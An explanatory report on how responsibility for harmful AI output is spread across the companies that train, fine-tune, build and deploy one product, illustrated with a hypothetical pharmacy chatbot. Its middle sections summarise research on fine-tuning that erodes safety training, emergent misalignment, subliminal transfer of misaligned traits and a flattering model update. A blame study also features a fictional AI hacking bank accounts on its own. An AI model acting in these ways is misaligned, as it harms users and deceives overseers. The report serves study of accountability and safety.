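# Tracing responsibility for AI misbehaviour when several companies build one product

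## Who stands between an AI model and the person it harms?

Most AI products are the work of several organisations. One company trains a foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which is a large model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Other companies then train the model further on specialist material, build an application around it, or put that application in front of customers and staff. Together, these organisations form the model's deployment chain. "Upstream" means closer to the training of the model, and "downstream" means closer to the people who use it or feel its effects. When the product harms someone, it is often hard to tell which organisation caused the harm, which could have prevented it and which has to answer for it.

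Other AI products also depend on chains like this. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a hypothetical tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool's maker buys a voice recognition model from another firm so that doctors can dictate their comments, then sells the tool to hospitals. A transcription error in a patient's file would involve at least three organisations.

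In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a general-purpose language model. Company B trains A's model further on medical text. Company C uses B's version to build a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Company D, a pharmacy chain, offers the chatbot on its website under its own brand. A customer asks how much of a painkiller she can take with her other tablets. The chatbot gives a dangerously high dose, and she takes it.

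### What each party controls and what it can see

A, the model developer, chooses the original training data and produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It also carries out the safety training, which makes the model refuse some requests and add warnings to others. But A normally doesn't know how the model will be used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not what others will do with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that developers cannot fully anticipate some risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database, because those risks arise only once the model is used with particular tools in a particular setting. For example, A can test whether its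 model gives the right maximum dose for a common painkiller, but it can't test the model against a database of leaflets that C has not built yet.

B, the fine-tuner, continues training the model on data it chooses, which changes the weights. B usually knows little about A's training data and may not even hold the changed weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two companies that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and now sell AI assistants to lawyers. The companies supplied the data, while OpenAI provided the model and earned money from the computing. B's model can therefore be partly a service that A runs.

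C, the app maker, does not change the model's weights, but it controls most of what surrounds them. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. It also decides which documents the software retrieves and adds to the question, which tools the model can call, what the filters block and what the logs record. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, sorts such components by whether they add information, alter the model's behaviour, personalise, suppress, or change only how the answer looks. Even a change in how the answer looks can matter, since a rule that keeps answers under fifty words could cut off the warning that follows a dose. C can read its own prompts and logs, but it knows B's model mainly through the answers it gives, so C can discover that the model gets a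 dose wrong without discovering why.

D is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority. It decides who may use the chatbot, for what purpose, and whether a pharmacist checks the answers. It knows its customers and hears their complaints, but it knows very little about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the same position in hiring under the EU's AI Act. A human resources department receives software with instructions for use, watches its output, and must be able to explain to applicants how the decision came about. The facts about the underlying model lie two steps upstream. (The vocabulary varies between authors. Reed and colleagues call the company that adapts a model the "deployer", and the AI Act has its own legal term, "provider", for whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and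 markets it or puts it into service under its own name.)

The customer is the user. She controls her question, including what she leaves out of it, such as a kidney complaint. She sees the answer, but normally not the system prompt or the name of the company that trained the model. She may not know that software is answering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI.

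If the customer had asked on behalf of her father, he would be an affected third party, someone who bears the result but had no part in producing it. Job applicants are in the same position when an employer uses software to rank them. An affected third party controls nothing in the chain, and usually has no contract with anyone in it and no copy of the conversation.

Real organisations do not fit these roles neatly. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the roles more finely, separating, for instance, the organisation that hosts a program from the one that sets it up. It also notes that in simple systems one organisation may do both and use the program as well. Where a chatbot lets users pick from several models, they share the choice of model with the app maker.

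### Three ways to arrange the chain

How much each party can see depends heavily on who runs the model. If one company did everything itself, it would hold the weights, the system prompt and the logs. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for web tasks, comes close to this. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see the context in which people use it. An investigator would find nearly all the records at OpenAI, except those of the outside websites and tools the agent uses. Most agent makers cannot do this because they have no model of their own. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only the developers of those models and some Chinese companies rely on models they trained themselves.

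The other agent makers mostly use a closed model through an interface, sending it text and getting text back without access to its weights. Only the model's developer can change the model or cut off a customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, is a service that businesses use to build agents for their own office work. It supports only OpenAI's models, and the business fills in a ready-made prompt template and sets the permissions. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the business cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see the other's contribution.

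The developer of a closed model often does not see the model's traffic, because a cloud company runs the model for customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. These terms can change for a single model. Under an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* page, customers who wanted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Under the later version, Anthropic no longer receives that text. AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, because Anthropic requires human review. Whether a developer could look up a harmful answer thus depends on the cloud company's terms as well as on the technology.

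A developer can also publish the weights, so that anyone can copy the model, change it and run it on their own machines. B could then examine A's model directly and alter it without asking. A would have no logs of what the copies produce and no practical way to recall them, and it might never learn that B exists. Open weights help an investigator study the model, but, as Neumann and Singh point out, the prompts, filters and other software that companies build around it can remain hidden.

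### How large the network is

A line from A to D is a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. Their map connects about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear only rarely.

Cen and colleagues call this structure a network because it contains cycles, where the links lead back to their starting point. Microsoft supplies computing to OpenAI and OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, so each is upstream of the other. Links also pass through intermediaries. According to one document in the collection, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI also has several roles, as a research lab, a model supplier and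 a chatbot deployer.

The figure of 9,700 describes an entire industry, not the chain behind any one product, and investments, partnerships and acts of regulation also count as links. Counting only companies with established ties that concern AI models leaves 1,204, which is probably a better guide to how many firms might be involved in a case like the pharmacy's.

The map is also an undercount, and probably a lopsided one. The searches started from 36 model developers, so the map is densest around them and thins out downstream, where most users are. It draws on public, mostly English documents, so an unannounced contract between C and D would not appear. Around 80% of the relationships in the filtered data rest on a single document. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, could not check the sources of four, and found one wrong detail. The extraction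 therefore looks sound, and omissions are a bigger worry than errors. The map also does not count individual models, which are far more numerous. Cen and colleagues cite a study by Laufer and others that covered two million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Even a complete list of the parties would not settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

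Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something causes an event if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the event. Suppose that C's database returned an outdated leaflet, that the model repeated the leaflet's figure without a warning, and that D had switched off a filter for high doses. These three facts together are enough to produce the dangerous answer, but any two of them are not. C and D are then both causes, and so are A and B to the extent that their training left the model prone to repeat what it retrieves. The test deliberately sets a low bar, so it identifies every cause without ranking them.

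The chatbot is also a cause, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be responsible in any other sense. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and they argue that it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Blame and liability therefore have to go to people and institutions.

To be morally responsible for a harm, a party must have caused it, had a real choice, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have breached a moral duty or taken less care than others can expect. If B trained on a respected textbook containing a misprint that no sensible check would have caught, B is a cause of the overdose but is not to blame for it. B would be to blame if it had run no checks at all.

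Legal liability is exposure to a sanction such as an order to pay compensation. In negligence, the main form of civil wrong in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the customer would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A party can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict product liability, a producer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility can fall on a party that did not contribute to the harm.

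The duty to give an account is a separate matter. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For D, the forum might be the customer, a court or the pharmacy regulator. D can owe an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. It may be able to produce the conversation, but it cannot explain why the model gave that figure. If its only contract is with C, it may not know that B exists, because B lies beyond D's accountability horizon, the point past which an organisation cannot see who else is involved or what they do.

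These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties, and not always fairly. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although engineering failures had contributed to the death. Porter and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human absorbs the legal consequences of failures elsewhere in the system. At D, that human would be the pharmacist whose job was to check the chatbot's answers.

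## Why does responsibility become unclear when several companies build one product?

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described it in government and called it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

People usually respond to this problem by holding either the person at the top responsible for everything below or the whole group responsible. Thompson argued that both approaches distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing what a junior official decided, and blaming a whole department treats the official who objected to a policy like the one who pushed it through. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by whether her act or omission contributed to the outcome (the causal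 criterion) and whether she acted freely and knowingly (the volitional criterion). Officials' excuses correspond to these criteria. An official who says "Someone else would have signed it anyway" is playing down her causal role, while one who says "I had no idea what the other department would do with my report" is pleading ignorance. Some excuses are good and some are not, so somebody has to examine them one by one. On this view, individuals can still be responsible when many people contribute to an outcome, though it is harder to establish which ones are.

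In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computing. When one person acts alone, that person usually both makes the decision and causes the harm. In an organisation, different people can do each. The programmer who wrote a faulty line may have had no say in releasing the program, and the manager who released it may not have known about the fault. Software makes this worse because teams build programs partly from components that other people wrote. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal.

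Many hands was one of four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which revisits them for machine learning, lists the other three as developers treating bugs as unavoidable, people blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies owning software without being liable for it. In the pharmacy case, these barriers would reinforce each other. A could say that all language models make mistakes like the wrong dose, D could say that the chatbot got it wrong, and C could point to terms of use that disclaim liability.

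### When suppliers keep running their part

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that AI has changed the problem since Nissenbaum wrote. In the 1990s, a software company that used another firm's code built it into its own product. Today the supplier often keeps running its part as a service, as with closed models. Each company keeps control of its own component, so typically none controls the whole chain. The companies may not have decided to work together, since each deals mainly with the companies next to it in the chain.

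The chain can also differ from one question to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, one service detects a face in a video and passes it to a second, which identifies the person and may alert a third. If no face appears, the other services play no part. Similarly, C's chatbot might consult an outside database about a herbal remedy but never about painkillers. It may not be clear until afterwards exactly who was involved.

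Cobbe and colleagues argue that the accountability horizon can be very close, meaning that a company may understand little about others only one or two steps away. This makes it hard to assess risks in advance, because a flaw in one service passes to every application that relies on it. The application's maker may notice only when its product behaves oddly. *Position is Power* (2025) points out, for example, that each organisation in a chain can add its own hidden system prompt instructions but can see only those it wrote. Suppose that B's service tells the model to sound confident and C tells it to be brief. Either instruction might be harmless alone, but together they could make the model give a number with no warning, and C would see only its own instruction.

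The companies also depend on each other unequally. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues described supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres also host the models of many smaller suppliers. C may rely on one supplier for its entire product, while the supplier has so many customers that losing C would hardly affect it. Smaller customers usually get standard contracts, and the supplier can change its terms or withdraw the service. C therefore has little power to demand A's test results, even if it knows they exist.

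### How engineers pass the problem on

Companies may leave safety work to others for financial reasons, but the way engineers organise their work can have the same effect. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across four continents. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to see preventing it as the job of someone else, almost always outside their own team.

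Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, which means splitting a large program into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. People can then treat harm as a detail of some other part. An engineer near the top of the chain compared the work to building a machine that makes pipes, and did not know how to stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, said he was not fully responsible for the underlying framework, which others had written. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further downstream, a technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users. But he worried about his own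 supplier, because his product depended on a Facebook platform that his firm did not control.

The researchers found their interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. But they do show that people can fail to take responsibility without acting in bad faith. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed to be facts, not making excuses. If the staff of A, B, C and D all reasoned as he did, each company would leave the dose check to another and nobody would do it.

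### Missing knowledge, missing control and missing names

Several different failures can hide behind the complaint that nobody is responsible, and they call for different remedies.

Each company may know too little to foresee the harm. Suppose A's tests showed that its model sometimes confuses adult and child doses when a document gives both, and A kept the results confidential. C knows that its leaflets print the two doses side by side, but not that this is dangerous. Reed and colleagues name confidentiality as the most likely reason why a firm that uses an AI system doesn't learn of its risks. Their other reasons are that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Sharing documents would not reveal a risk of that last kind, because no company has a record of it, so someone would have to test the finished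 chatbot.

Perhaps no single company controls enough of the product to repair the fault. If C discovers the confusion, it can add a filter, but it cannot retrain the model. B can train the model further, but perhaps only by the methods that A's service allows. A can improve the original model, but it does not decide when B and C will adopt the new version. D can change none of this, but it can always stop the harm by taking the chatbot off its website.

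Responsibility may be unclear because no company was given the job of checking the model's answers. Suppose all four companies know that the model makes mistakes with doses and that a pharmacist would catch them. C assumes that D's pharmacists will check the answers, while D assumes that it has bought a product that needs no checking. This is the easiest of the failures to fix, because the companies already have the knowledge and control they need, and a sentence in a contract or a regulation could assign the job.

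A chain can also have enough knowledge and control to prevent harm, but with each held by a different company. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Fraser and Suzor that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have both at the same time. A may know about the confusion over doses while D has the off switch. Together they could have prevented the overdose, but neither could have done so alone.

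### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that adding parties to a story changes how people judge the ones already in it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) presented British and American participants with a fictional case in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, judged by 78 people, the user only asked the system to make money quickly and then went shopping. The system chose hacking on its own, and the developer had not done enough security testing. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82 out of 100, the AI system's at 68 and the user's at 36. In another version, judged by 81 people, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system even though its tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks. The user's blame rose to 88 and the AI system's fell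 to 49. The developer's was 78, not significantly different from the first version.

An earlier group judged the vague request without any mention of the developer and gave the user a blame rating of 50, compared with 36 when the developer was mentioned. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming the developer did not force them to blame the user less. Another group read that the AI system consisted of a language model and a tool that carried out the model's plans, and gave the user only 28 for the same request. These comparisons are between separate experiments, and the drop from 50 to 36 only narrowly reached statistical significance. Still, both results fit the worry about many hands, because participants blamed the person who started the chain less when they read about more contributors.

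Jurors in a real case cannot assign a share of fault to software, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where that share would go instead. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two fictional cases each, such as one in which an AI system leaked an author's manuscript. They divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, the user and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

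One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the system's share was reassigned, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%. The deployer's share would have risen to 55% if it had absorbed the system's. Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, 73% moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user. This includes people who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, and 27% moved more blame to the victim or the user than proportional scaling would have. Which measure is better depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything its system does, and an experiment cannot settle that.

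The pharmacy's customer is both the user and the victim, so any blame shifted to either would fall on her. Where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, she would also receive less money. Neither experiment shows how people would divide the remaining blame among A, B, C and D. Carro and Lagnado's case had no company between the developer and the user. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one party, reasoning that companies can settle their shares by contract.

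### Is responsibility lost or only scattered?

*No One to Blame* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from problems like these. It describes nine categories of conditions that, it argues, make accountability for AI impossible, including gaps between organisations in a supply chain and the inability to trace a harm to its source.

In philosophy, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls it "too quick" to infer that individual responsibility falls short whenever several people produce an outcome together. Different people can be responsible for different features of an outcome, which is not the same as nobody being responsible for it. In the earlier case of the outdated leaflet and the disabled filter, C and D each bear some responsibility, though neither caused the overdose alone.

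Ordinary supply chains also involve many companies. A car maker buys brakes from one firm, which buys metal from another, and courts still decide who pays when the brakes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that tracing the events behind a plane crash usually leads in many directions, yet nobody concludes that airlines and manufacturers cannot be held legally responsible. Under strict liability, courts don't even need to establish who was careless. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands had already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems. This objection seems right about compensation, since a legislature could make D liable and the customer would then know whom to sue.

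But D would still not know what to repair, or which supplier to ask for its money back. After a crash, investigators can often recover the brakes and test them, but a supplier may have updated or replaced a chatbot's model since it gave the harmful answer. Reed and colleagues add that an AI agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate. Testing one component may also reveal little about the whole. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues write that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional ones. This can be true alongside Widder and Nafus's apparently opposite finding, because companies divide the work into modules but the resulting behaviour does not divide along the same lines.

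Hopkins and colleagues also find few common standards and little reliable record-keeping along the chain, so each company can plausibly blame another. They call this a "nobody's fault" environment. The technology does not cause this part of the problem. C could keep a copy of every answer and record which model version produced it, and A could tell its customers about known failures. Ignorance is one excuse Thompson's officials could offer, but it is much weaker for a company that chose not to keep the record.

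## Which layer caused a harmful output?

Suppose that C did keep a log of the customer's conversation. The log contains her question, the leaflet that the software retrieved and the answer with the dangerous dose. An investigator can't tell from the log whether the dose came from A's original training, B's medical training, C's system prompt or the leaflet itself. Each of these is a layer of the product, and changing any of them can change the answer. Researchers have measured these effects by changing one layer while keeping the others fixed. An investigator can use the same method on a single product, although it often requires access that no one company has.

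### How each layer can change an answer

Fine-tuning can weaken the model developer's safety training even when the fine-tuner means no harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary sets of instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and measured the share of answers to which a grading model gave its highest harmfulness rating. That share rose from about 5% to about 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Meta's Llama 2. Both models are now old, but the result shows how B could train on accurate medical text and still lose some of A's warnings.

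Narrow training can also change behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. A model trained on similar flawed code almost never did either when the user in the examples had asked for the flaws for a computer security class, so the flaws alone don't explain the effect.

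Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of spillover in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained smaller open models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Those datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, so a medical textbook with a few errors is unlikely to do as much damage. But if B tests only its model's medical answers, it could miss a change in the model's answers on other subjects.

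Training data can carry traits that nobody can see in it. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the lists came from a misaligned model, nearly 10% of the second model's answers were misaligned, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The figure was under 1% when the lists came from an ordinary model. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base. If B trained on text written by another version of A's model, an investigator might find nothing by reading the text, and would need the lineage of B's model, the record of which models and datasets it came from.

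The system prompt can have side effects too. *Position is Power* tested six commercial models from 2024. The researchers told each model that it was talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked it to describe all the groups. They named the audience in either the system prompt or the user's message, and used a classifier to score the descriptions for negative sentiment from 0 to 1. For each group described, they measured the gap between its most and least negative scores across audiences. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average gap was 0.335 wider when the audience was named in the system prompt. The difference was 0.127 for GPT-4o and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

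In one case, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as people who only claim to be moderate and who help to preserve inequality. When the user supplied the same information, the description was neutral. Moving the information also changed how models ranked candidates for resources such as organ transplants. A company could therefore slant a model's answers by adding a harmless-looking line about its customers. The experiment did not combine several companies' prompts, so it measures the effect of where information is placed and not the effect of conflicting instructions.

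Retrieved documents, tools and memory supply material that the model may trust too much or too little. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) brings together several experiments on this, including one in which researchers gave models the same false claim, word for word, under different labels. Models pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it seemed to be their own earlier reasoning. The label that C's software puts on a leaflet, and not only the leaflet's text, could therefore affect the model's output.

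In another experiment, coding agents repaired several bugs in turn. They fixed 58.9% when each repair started from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. In a third experiment, a model playing a repeated game cooperated 6.9% of the time. After the researchers replaced all but two of its 80 remembered rounds with invented friendly ones, it cooperated 97.4% of the time, though weaker models changed less.

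C's product may also change when C has changed nothing, because the developer has updated the model behind it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became more cautious, with the share of sensitive questions it answered directly falling from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5 became less cautious, with its share rising from 2% to 8%. Developers can miss such changes too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, a problem the company's pre-release tests had not caught.

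### The substitution test

These experiments show what could have happened to the customer, but not what did. To find out more, an investigator can run her question through the product again with one layer replaced. This is a substitution test, and it has four steps:

1. Freeze everything that went into the answer, including the question, the earlier conversation, the system prompt, the retrieved leaflet, the model version and its settings.
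2. Replace one layer with a reference version and leave the rest alone. To test B's training, use A's original model instead. To test C's prompt, use a plain one that only asks the model to answer the question.
3. Run each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same input.
4. Ask a pharmacist who doesn't know which version produced which answer to count the dangerous ones, then compare the rates.

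Suppose that the test gives these rates of dangerous answers, which are invented:

| | Plain prompt | C's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's original model | 0.5% | 1% |
| B's fine-tuned model | 2% | 6% |

B's training alone raises the rate by 1.5 points, and C's prompt alone raises it by 0.5 points. If the two effects added up, the finished chatbot would be dangerous 2.5% of the time. The actual rate is 6%. The extra 3.5 points are the interaction, the harm that appears only when both layers are present. A confident model and an instruction to be brief could combine this way.

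One way to split the total rise of 5.5 points between the companies is the Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the layers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each layer's contribution across those orders. If B's fine-tuning comes first, it adds 1.5 points and C's prompt then adds 4. If C's prompt comes first, it adds 0.5 points and B's fine-tuning then adds 5. The average is 3.25 points for the fine-tuning and 2.25 for the prompt.

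This precise-looking split is a convention, and other splits fit the same data. The experiment measured four rates, and none of them is 3.25%. The Shapley method gives each company its own separate effect plus half of the interaction (1.75 points). Dividing the interaction in proportion to the separate effects would give B about 4.1 points and C about 1.4. Following the order in which the companies worked would give B 1.5 points and C 4.

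Even the size of the interaction depends on whether we expect the effects to add or multiply. B's training alone multiplies the original rate by four and C's prompt alone doubles it, so someone who expected the effects to multiply would predict 4% and find only 2 points unexplained. The results also depend on the choice of reference. If the plain prompt had told the model to include a warning with every dose, every number in the left-hand column could have been different.

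Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets a set of conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that two contributors who always add the same amount get equal shares. These conditions are judgements about fairness. They are sensible for dividing a bill, but further runs of the chatbot could not confirm them. For repairing the product, the table is more useful than the shares, because it shows that removing B's training would cut the rate from 6% to 1% and replacing C's prompt would cut it to 2%.

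### How many runs, and what to freeze

Measuring rare harms takes many runs. In 100 runs each, the original model with a plain prompt would produce on average 0.5 dangerous answers and B's model 2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the interaction of 3.5 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. With 10,000 runs, the margin would shrink to about 0.6. Each extra layer also doubles the number of versions to test, so testing every combination of five layers takes 32 versions.

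Freezing the inputs can hide part of an effect. If C's prompt also changed the software's search terms, it may have caused the database to return the wrong leaflet. A test that supplies the same leaflet every time would miss this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make a similar distinction for agents. Holding the state of the world fixed isolates the direct effect of what the agent sees, but the investigator has to restart from a point before the suspected cause to capture the total effect.

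An agent restarted from a saved point may not repeat its original run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in simulated tasks, where tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each one. The restarted runs always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every restarted run matched the original. The final score never differed, so comparing only scores would have missed the problem. A fixed script made the moves in these tests, and whether such mismatches would change a language model's behaviour has not been measured.

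Counting what the failures have in common can't replace the test, because a feature shared by most failures may be just as common when nothing goes wrong. The same paper gives an example. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful ones had reached the agent through the response of an outside service, but 84.6% of all the tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers could not tell whether the route made any difference. Likewise, if C found that most overdoses followed a database search, it would have to check how many harmless answers did too before blaming the search.

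### Cascades

Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way effects build up as one component passes its output to the next. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's service classifies all this as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic response, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each component does roughly what its maker designed it to do, but together they turn a passing complaint into a workplace case.

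A cascade can make a product much more dangerous even if no single component changes much. Suppose that C's database returns an outdated leaflet for 2% of questions, the model repeats the leaflet's wrong dose half the time, and a filter misses 30% of those answers. Then 0.3% of questions get a dangerous answer. If the three figures rise to 3%, 70% and 50%, none has doubled, but the overall rate is 1.05%, three and a half times as high. If a different company maintained each component, each might test its own change and find it acceptable.

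Components can also weaken or cancel one another's effects, so a fault in one may stay hidden until someone replaces another. Neumann and Singh argue that tests of models and single components leave out the combination, while tests of the finished application show that something went wrong but often not why. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common cascades are. The case for testing combinations is still strong, because in the invented table neither B's training alone nor C's prompt alone comes close to producing the final rate. If a hospital links four systems from different suppliers, there would be many more combinations to check.

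### Can software find the culprit?

Because replaying every combination is slow, researchers are trying to automate the search. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a checker, share a task. The software searches the log of a failed task for the agent and the step that caused the failure.

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. In each run, experts marked the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. At first, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* reported that even reasoning models generally had an accuracy below 10%. It trained a small model on runs that had been replayed with corrections or deliberately broken, and this model beat much larger ones by up to 18 percentage points.

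General-purpose models have since improved a great deal. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on part of Who&When. On short logs, which average 9 steps, the best accuracy was 66.7% for identifying the agent and 52.4% for identifying the step. On long logs, which average 29 steps, the best results were 82.1% and 39.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so a single log changes the result by more than three points. Newer models may do better.

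The same researchers found that small open models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. Qwen 7B identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues also brought some of this information into the model's answers, but both techniques need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

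Other methods track how errors spread between agents. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which one agent correctly calculates that two US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu, are the farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passes into the final answer. BLADE checks such handovers to separate agents that introduce an error from those that only pass it on. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the right step in 57.6% of cases, averaged over five datasets, and came first or joint first among eight methods on every dataset. However, that average overstates its accuracy on natural failures, which was 54.0% on the short logs from Who&When and 31.0% on the long ones, compared with 80.9% on a dataset in which researchers had inserted the error themselves.

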